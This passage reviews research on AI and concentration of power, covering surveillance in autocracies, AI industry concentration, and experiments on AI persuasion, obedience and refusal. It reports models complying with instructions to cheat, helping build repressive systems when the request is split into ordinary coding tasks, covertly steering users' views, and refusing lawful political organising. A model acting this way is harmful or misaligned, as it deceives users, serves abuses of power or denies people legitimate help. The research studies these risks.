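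One reason is that somebody has to act on what the cameras record. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, who points out that dictators have relied on local police and neighbourhood workers for this, and have had little way to check whether they were really patrolling. Newer systems are meant to automate more of the work. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports on a Chinese patent for AI that would combine sound sensors, cameras and official reports to warn police as soon as a gathering starts to form. It would also review recordings of gatherings it missed in order to improve. A patent shows only what someone hopes to build, and the system may never work as described.

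Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu argues that a dictator who can't tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone fairly content. If the dictator can identify opponents, he can punish them and spend less on everybody else. Xu compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance at different times, and found that surveillance led them to spend more on public security and less on public goods. Selectorate theory would predict this pattern for a ruler who needs fewer supporters. The finding is convincing only if the counties that acquired surveillance early were not already changing in other ways.

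In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215. Established democracies averaged 18 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, but they didn't buy more of other advanced technologies. Established democracies showed no such pattern.

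Countries that bought surveillance AI also tended to see their democratic institutions weaken in the same years. That doesn't show that the AI was responsible, because a government that wanted more control might buy cameras and pressure judges at the same time. The list of deals comes largely from company announcements and news reports, so it will miss sales that both sides kept quiet. Carrozza and colleagues nevertheless think that aspiring autocrats have the most to gain from buying the technology. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local police stations before it added AI, and a government without such a network can now buy some of the same ability to monitor people.

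### Does oil money free rulers from their people?

The comparison between AI and oil assumes that governments with oil money have less need to answer to taxpayers. Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. His 2013 review of later research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

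Comparing countries can mislead because oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. Dictatorship may also cause dependence on oil. If a dictatorship drives away other industries, oil will make up most of the remaining economy, and it will look as though oil caused the dictatorship.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. If anything, they became more democratic. This method controls for differences between countries that stay the same over time, but it can miss oil's effect on a monarchy that was authoritarian before it found oil and still is. Such a country shows no change, even if it would have become a democracy without the oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to correct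 for this by comparing oil states with neighbours that had little oil.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross replied that the two centuries should not be treated as a single period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and kept the money. If a country's oil earns a profit of 100 a year and a foreign company keeps 85, the government gets 15. If the government later takes 80, its oil income rises more than fivefold with no change in production. After reanalysing the data, Andersen and Ross agreed that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that oil had been a pronounced obstacle to democracy since about 1980.

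This interpretation seems better because it explains both sets of results and fits the theory, which is about government revenue rather than oil. But it rests on a few decades of data, and many of the largest oil producers are neighbours in the Middle East that have much else in common.

If Andersen and Ross are right, a government would still depend on its taxpayers during an AI boom as long as private companies kept the profits. The danger would come when the state took a large share. This is a problem for proposals to spread the gains from AI by taxing capital heavily, such as Trammell and Patel's, because the tax would also give the government an income that didn't depend on people's work. The danger is greater in autocracies, since most of this research is about oil keeping dictators in power rather than bringing democracies down.

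### Did mass armies win people rights?

Governments that need millions of soldiers might have to offer them something in return. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) examines when and why governments needed so many, using data on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew much larger in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply them. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when missiles and precision weapons could do much of the damage from a distance. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army, made little difference to the share of people who served.

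Onorato and colleagues had to estimate population for years without data, and they warn that the figures for the Chinese army may be too high. Railways also reached the great powers at about the same time as factories and mass schooling, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to railways.

The argument also requires that soldiers in large armies got something in return for serving. Scheve and Stasavage looked for such a reward in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), which tracks the top inheritance tax rate in 19 countries over two centuries. Governments raised taxes on large inheritances when they mobilised much of the population for war, while giving more people the vote had little effect. Mass warfare therefore seems to have led to higher taxes on the rich, but most of the evidence comes from the two world wars, which are a small sample even though many countries fought in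 them.

The link between conscription and voting rights is looser. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. But Napoleon drafted tens of thousands of men every year without giving them any real say in government. According to *Drafting the Great Army*, a study of his conscription system, draft dodging soon became an obstacle. The men who dodged the draft had some leverage, but they used it individually to avoid serving.

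Rulers can also make people willing to fight by persuading them to identify with the nation, and so may not need to offer them a vote. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that governments with conscript armies provided more public goods and took less for themselves, but also worked to give the population a common national identity.

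Dozens of countries became democracies between the 1970s and the 1990s, as mass armies were going out of use, so people evidently didn't need to be useful as soldiers to gain political rights. This is only partly reassuring, because they were still needed as workers and taxpayers. Advanced AI could end the need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers within a few years, and no country in the data has been through that.

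### Radio in Germany

Control of information is easier to study when that control changes suddenly, as it did in Germany in 1933. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used the location and power of transmitters to calculate how well people in 958 districts could receive radio. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception.

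Radio was almost free of politics until 1929, when the democratic government began broadcasting in its own favour and gave the Nazis hardly any airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. He had never been on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

| Election | Who controlled political broadcasts | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
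|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The democratic government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Districts with good reception tended to be richer and more urban, but that can't easily explain why the effect of radio reversed when its owners changed. Adena and colleagues also found no effect on election results from before the broadcasts became political. The 1933 figure is less certain, because the Nazis were arresting Communists and attacking Social Democratic meetings during the same campaign. If they did more of this where reception was good, some of the three points was due to violence rather than radio.

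The Nazis' coalition partner won 8 percent of the vote, which gave the two parties a narrow majority. If the partner's vote had stayed the same without radio, they would have had about 49 percent, three points less. But to set up a dictatorship by law, the Nazis needed two-thirds of parliament, which they reached by arresting Communist members and winning over the Catholic Centre Party.

Radio did not put Hitler in office either. The Nazi vote had just fallen from 37 to 33 percent when President Hindenburg appointed him after negotiations among politicians who hoped to restrain him. Once in office, Hitler gained control of radio, which won him votes. The previous government had made it easier for him to take control in 1932 by putting the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry. A government that centralises AI to keep it away from extremists takes a similar risk, because it can't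 choose its successor.

The effect of antisemitic broadcasts in the later 1930s depended on a town's history. They led to more denunciations of Jews in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers traced partly through massacres during the Black Death, and to fewer in towns with sizeable Jewish communities and no such history. An AI system can adapt its message to each person, which radio could not do, so experiments with today's models are a better guide than these broadcasts to how well people would resist persuasion by AI.

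### How far the results carry over to advanced AI

Comparing places can miss an effect that reaches all of them. If facial recognition frightened protest organisers equally throughout China, protests would fall in every prefecture and the comparison would show no effect. Comparing places can also exaggerate an effect. If ten protests moved from a prefecture with police AI to one without it, the first would have ten fewer and the second ten more, so the difference between them would change by 20 even though the total stayed the same.

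The sizes of the effects are even harder to extrapolate. In the Chinese study, one standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. If that relationship were linear, four standard deviations would remove the effect entirely, but hardly any prefecture had that much AI, and the first systems a police force buys may help more than later ones. AI that replaced most staff would be even further outside the data. It would also change things that these studies could treat as fixed, such as whether police need recruits and whether citizens have jobs to strike from.

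A loop also needs every step to work, and researchers have measured the steps separately. If police AI has almost no effect on unrest, which the confidence interval allows, then more innovative suppliers would do little to help the government survive. Six years of data also cannot show whether a regime has made itself permanent.

A shift towards more capable AI might show up early in police staffing. Beraja and colleagues found that departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, but more of the officers they did hire worked at desks, where people still had to interpret what the AI found. Newer AI could do much of that desk work. If departments stopped hiring for it without losing any control over protest, they would depend on fewer people who could refuse an order.

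## Measurements of concentration in the AI industry

An advantage can reinforce itself only if it lasts long enough for its holder to reinvest it. Data on today's AI industry roughly show how much of each market the largest companies control and how long the leaders stay ahead. Many of the figures are estimates because AI companies publish little about their chips and customers.

### One index for every layer of supply

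The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of a market. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

If the two largest companies merge, the index rises to 5,400. A complete monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 before the merger and 1.9 after. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

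Using the data available in July 2026, Akimitsu calculated this index for most of the layers of supply that AI depends on.

| Layer | Shares counted by | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, July 2026 | Company | 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | Company | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | Company | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | Company | About 57% | 4,174 |
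| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | Company | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Company | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining, 2024 | Country | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing, 2024 | Country | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium production, 2025 | Country | China, 99% | 9,804 |

The markets for models and cloud computing, which get most of the attention from regulators, are the least concentrated. But the mineral figures treat each country as one participant, which raises the index. In Akimitsu's data, the index for frontier models released in 2025 is about 490 when counted by company and at least 4,000 when counted by country, because China released 79 of the 164 models and the United States released 68. The pattern does hold within the chip industry, where all the figures are for companies.

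The figure for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service software developers use to send requests to many models. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy from the company that developed the model. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, which is probably far more than their share of business spending.

Business spending is much more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those three shares alone give an index of 2,770. Menlo's estimates for 2023 were 50 percent for OpenAI, 12 percent for Anthropic and 7 percent for Google, which give about 2,690. Anthropic overtook OpenAI within two years, but the market remained about as concentrated.

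A high index doesn't always mean that a supplier can make AI more expensive. When the price of an input rises, the product's cost rises by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If gallium made up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1 percent. Akimitsu therefore considers losing the supply altogether the main danger. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

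### Chips and computing power

According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. More companies share ownership of AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. That would leave almost none of that 71 percent for Meta and Oracle, so Epoch AI's estimate seems more plausible.

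Google has around 25 percent of all AI computing power sold since 2022, more than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three-quarters of Google's computing power comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than its competitors do.

Many AI developers use computers they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

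| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If these five companies were the whole market, the index would be about 2,200, equivalent to a market split equally among four or five companies. OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing power as two years earlier, but Google DeepMind may have had more, because its estimated range extends well above OpenAI's central estimate.

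### How long a lead lasts

If leads in AI compounded, the same company would stay in front and its lead would grow. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to check both. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, 17 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. They kept it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

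The lead changed nine times in that period, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the release dates in Epoch AI's list imply that OpenAI led for about 86 percent of the period, or about 80 percent excluding GPT-4's first year. Google DeepMind led twice, for about six weeks in total. The number of changes makes the contest look more open than it was, because OpenAI kept regaining the lead.

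The same list shows how far the leader was ahead of the best model from any other company.

| Date | Leading model | Best model from another company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | LLaMA-65B (Meta) | 16.5 |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 7.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Grok 4 (xAI) | 3.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 2.0 |
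| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 5.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.8 |

The first gap is a rough estimate, because Epoch AI has few scores from that time, and the last is well within the margin of error. Even so, the gaps show no sign of steady growth. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's lead in April 2026 equaled about five months of progress at that rate, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 47 days.

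Leads further up the supply chain last much longer. ASML still has no competitor in the machines that print the most advanced chips. The index for gallium rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan had stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and Akimitsu argues that China's refiners have since lowered their costs through experience. This looks more like a compounding advantage than anything in the market for models. Other countries could rebuild their own production, since gallium occurs wherever there is aluminium ore, but doing so would take money and time, and a new producer would have to survive a price war.

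### How far behind the followers are

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. That is slightly longer than its previous estimate of three months, for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once benchmarks can't reliably distinguish it from the older closed model. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the average lag for 2026 is six months. These estimates may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

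The lag varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in a summary from October 2026.

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was a stronger Chinese model at the time, scoring almost two points higher on Epoch AI's index. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, between the scores of the models that took the lead in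 February and March.

Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent. Such percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is. On Epoch AI's index, eight points is only 5 percent of a score of 160, but gaining them takes seven months at the recent pace. Lags in months can mislead too. A seven-month lag is 3.5 points if the frontier gains six points a year, as it did with models that don't reason at length before answering, but about eight points if the frontier gains 14 points a year.

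Falling prices also limit what a leader can earn from a particular model. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* found that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a common test fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, halving about every three months. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost in January 2025. In August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year earlier or less. These older figures describe capabilities that many companies can already supply. A developer can still charge a high price for work that only the newest model can do.

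### Models the public can't use

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. So for almost four months, OpenAI had a better model than any it had released, more than twice as long as the typical public lead. It kept improving o3 during that time, so the December version may have been weaker than the released one.

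Developers sometimes give selected partners access to a model before the public. Partner organisations used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. The timing suggests how useful early access to one model might be, although it doesn't prove that Mythos found the flaws. That access would also have been useful to anyone who wanted to attack the same software.

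A private lead matters most if the company can use it to build the next model. The public record can't rule this out, because a company far ahead internally might release only enough to stay slightly ahead in public. But its rivals also have unreleased models, and OpenAI lost the public lead to Google DeepMind three weeks before o3 came out. If OpenAI was holding back its best work, the delay gave its customers a reason to switch to a better model.

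### Rivalry within a small group

The lead changes often and competitors quickly imitate the leader, which suggests that no developer has found a way to use its lead to get further ahead. However, only three companies have held the lead since GPT-4, and the cost of competing with them keeps rising. According to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

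Newcomers have had mixed results. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 was only 0.6 points behind the leader. A year later, Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind, even though xAI had some of the world's largest data centres. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released the same month, outscored the latest models from both xAI and Meta. A company outside the top five in computing power can therefore get close to the frontier, at least on public benchmarks. It might do so by relying on talented researchers or by training its model on the output of a better one, but neither method has yet put a newcomer in first place.

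Competition might become harsher if computing power runs short. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so their use could grow faster than the total supply. Once they use most of it, each can grow quickly only by outbidding the others or waiting for manufacturers to build more chips. AI companies and their suppliers already spend close to $1 trillion a year on equipment and data centres, so speeding this up further would be hard to pay for. The richest developer could then hold its rivals back by buying chips. It can't easily do this while supply is growing faster than any one company can spend.

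So far the evidence fits rivalry within a small group better than it fits a runaway leader or an open market. Rivalry limits what any one company can do, but it gives less protection against the group as a whole. If three developers all want the same weak safety law, their competition to build the best model does little to counter their combined influence on that law.

### Lobbying and campaign spending

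AI developers still spend little on lobbying compared with what they earn. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million in 2025, according to federal disclosures. OpenAI's spending was up from $1.8 million in 2024 and came to roughly 0.02 percent of its revenue, the same share that Google spent in 2014. Meta spent about $26 million, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Much more money has gone into elections, most of it to support lighter regulation of AI. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It supports candidates who oppose strict state regulation of AI, and said it raised $125 million that year. By February 2026, Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million that month to Public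 First Action, which supports candidates who want more AI regulation.

The results have been less one-sided than the spending. AI companies and investors lobbied Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill, as its first target. New York's governor signed the bill in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to California's less demanding law and may have given the industry part of what it wanted.

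Campaign spending can also influence legislation without changing an election result. Legislators who see a group spend millions against a colleague may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and counting votes or dollars would miss this effect. However, companies often spend most when they expect to lose, so a large budget can be a sign of weakness.

### Why market share is not political power

A company can dominate its market and still not get what it wants from governments. ASML has no competitors, but it has never delivered one of its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government declined to renew its export licence in 2019 after pressure from the United States. ASML loses those sales, while its monopoly gives the Netherlands and its ally, the United States, a way to put pressure on China.

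The index also treats every company as independent, although many depend on one another. Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic and rent computers to it, and Google also competes with it. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. If one of these suppliers demanded something in return for continued access, its influence over AI would be much greater than its share of the model market suggests.

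Political power can also come from money or office, even with very little market share. SpaceXAI was probably fifth among the frontier developers in computing power at the end of 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections and then led an effort from inside the White House to cut the federal workforce. He left in May 2025 and soon quarrelled publicly with the president. He gained that influence and lost much of it within a year, for reasons that had little to do with the company's market share.

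## Experiments on persuasion, obedience and loyalty in AI systems

Researchers can test some of the ways AI might give power to the people who control it. They can check whether AI changes people's minds, whether it carries out orders that people would refuse, and whether auditors can detect a secret loyalty in it.

### Persuasion in open conversation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders who could win prizes for persuading people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals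 of a major international competition. These debaters chose the policies that everyone argued about and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
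| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying their earlier conversations and the AI that had beaten them. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the limits. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

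AI also persuaded people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

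Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns might get better systems than poor ones. Even if every campaign had the same systems, the companies supplying them could decide which positions the systems would argue for. Developers already make different choices about this. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with organisations that can afford professional campaigners.

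### Persuasion that users aren't meant to notice

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a company could change people's political views during ordinary chatbot use, since most people don't spend 14 minutes debating public policy with a chatbot. They built a chatbot with many features of commercial ones and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they divided 3,160 people into groups.

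For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it may not have changed the vote at all. On a more sensitive three-question scale, covert persuasion had a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

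One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. The mentions were also short. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the difference. Users whose earlier chats offered more chances to bring up basic income had over twice as many persuasive conversations, yet they changed their minds no more than the others.

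The comparison favors open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as quickly as AI's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the 21-point effect would shrink to about 3 points within several months. A company could repeat the conversation, but only with users willing to have the same argument again.

Users also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't use it any less during the experiment. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the attempt easier to detect. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Competition helps deter covert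 persuasion because annoyed users can switch to another chatbot. This deterrent would be weaker under a government that allowed only one chatbot.

Small effects can still matter in a close election. If 40 percent of voters use the same chatbot and it raises one candidate's share of their votes by 1 percentage point, that candidate's national share rises by 0.4 points. In a two-candidate race, the margin changes by 0.8 points, which is more than the margin in Arizona, Georgia or Wisconsin in the 2020 presidential election. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. A company might get larger effects by training a model to be persuasive or steering it towards biased sources, neither of which they tried. So far, the evidence suggests that a chatbot's owner might change the result of a very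 close vote but couldn't quietly control what most people think.

### Who carries out a dishonest order

In theories of coups, soldiers and officials have some power because they can refuse orders. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and AI systems refuse instructions to cheat. The experiment used a game in which players roll a die in private and earn more for reporting higher numbers. Some participants wrote instructions for an agent to report the rolls for them, and some of these instructions asked the agent to cheat as much as possible. The researchers gave the same instructions to people and to AI models. The people earned a bonus for following them.

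*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports how often people and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with instructions to cheat fully. People complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, the rates were 26 percent for people and 61 percent for GPT-4.

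This difference would matter more in a plan that needed many helpers. If a fraud required ten agents to cheat and each decided independently, all ten would cheat about once in 6,000 attempts at a compliance rate of 42 percent, and nearly half the time at 93 percent. Ten copies of one AI model probably wouldn't decide independently, because they would tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so the chance that all ten cheat could be close to 93 percent. If the model reliably refused, all ten copies would refuse and the plan would fail.

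AI may also make it easier to give a dishonest order. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95 percent were honest. When they set a dial for an AI system anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues counted every other setting as at least partial cheating, which may be harsh on someone who chose the middle without much thought. When participants had to write instructions in plain language, they didn't clearly ask AI to cheat more than they asked people to. The danger seems greatest when someone can set a goal and leave the method to the AI, as a minister might by asking for fewer protests.

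The models in these experiments are now old, and they complied with requests to cheat much less when explicitly told not to cheat. People refuse less often in some settings than they did in this one. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Stanley Milgram reported that 26 of 40 people followed an experimenter's instructions to keep shocking another person, up to what they believed were the machine's strongest shocks. A soldier who may go to prison for disobeying has more reason to obey than someone playing for a few cents.

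### Rules against helping people seize power

Some developers now tell their models to refuse certain political requests. According to *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says they should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's published rules say its models should not erode civic participation.

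To follow such rules, a model has to judge what is legitimate, often with little information. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall gives the example of an official who wants help to "streamline content moderation workflows", which could be routine administration or part of a censorship system. Hall also presents the argument that models shouldn't be expected to refuse, because a democracy already has laws and elections to govern its officials and shouldn't let private companies overrule them.

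In March 2026, Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios, including requests to build mass surveillance systems and to find and target a company's critics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. AI systems scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgements.

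Other tests have found weaker resistance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied with 8 of 18 requests involving disinformation and censorship. In one case it refused to help suppress dissidents, but then described how a surveillance system might identify a protest's organisers.

Martorell and colleagues asked 24 American and Chinese models for help with milder requests that involved no illegal or harmful methods. The models refused 23.6 percent of requests in which the user wanted to gain power by taking it from others. The rate was 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault, because people routinely compete for promotions and contracts. But the rate depended little on how powerful the user already was. If the models help dominant people about as readily as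 newcomers, they do little to stop an existing advantage from growing.

Developers can train models to resist more. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reported that Anthropic had begun using his test to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. Some of that improvement may be specific to the test, so the newsletter called for more scenarios and for keeping them hidden from the models until evaluation.

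AI models that refuse more requests don't always protect people better from their rulers. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the country involved. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request was about China. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the people wanted to organise in support of the government. Such refusals would help a ruler who depended on keeping citizens disorganised.

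### Dividing a harmful job into harmless tasks

A model that refuses to design a system of repression may still help maintain one. In Hall's hardest scenarios, the request was an ordinary programming task, but the surrounding code made the authoritarian purpose plain. All five models complied almost every time. For example, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database that gave citizens social credit scores. In one of the rare refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents.

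Large organisations normally divide work in this way, and AI may do it too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared Claude agents working alone with teams of nine, in which a manager agent gave each of the others part of the job. The agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how many patients to put at risk to save money.

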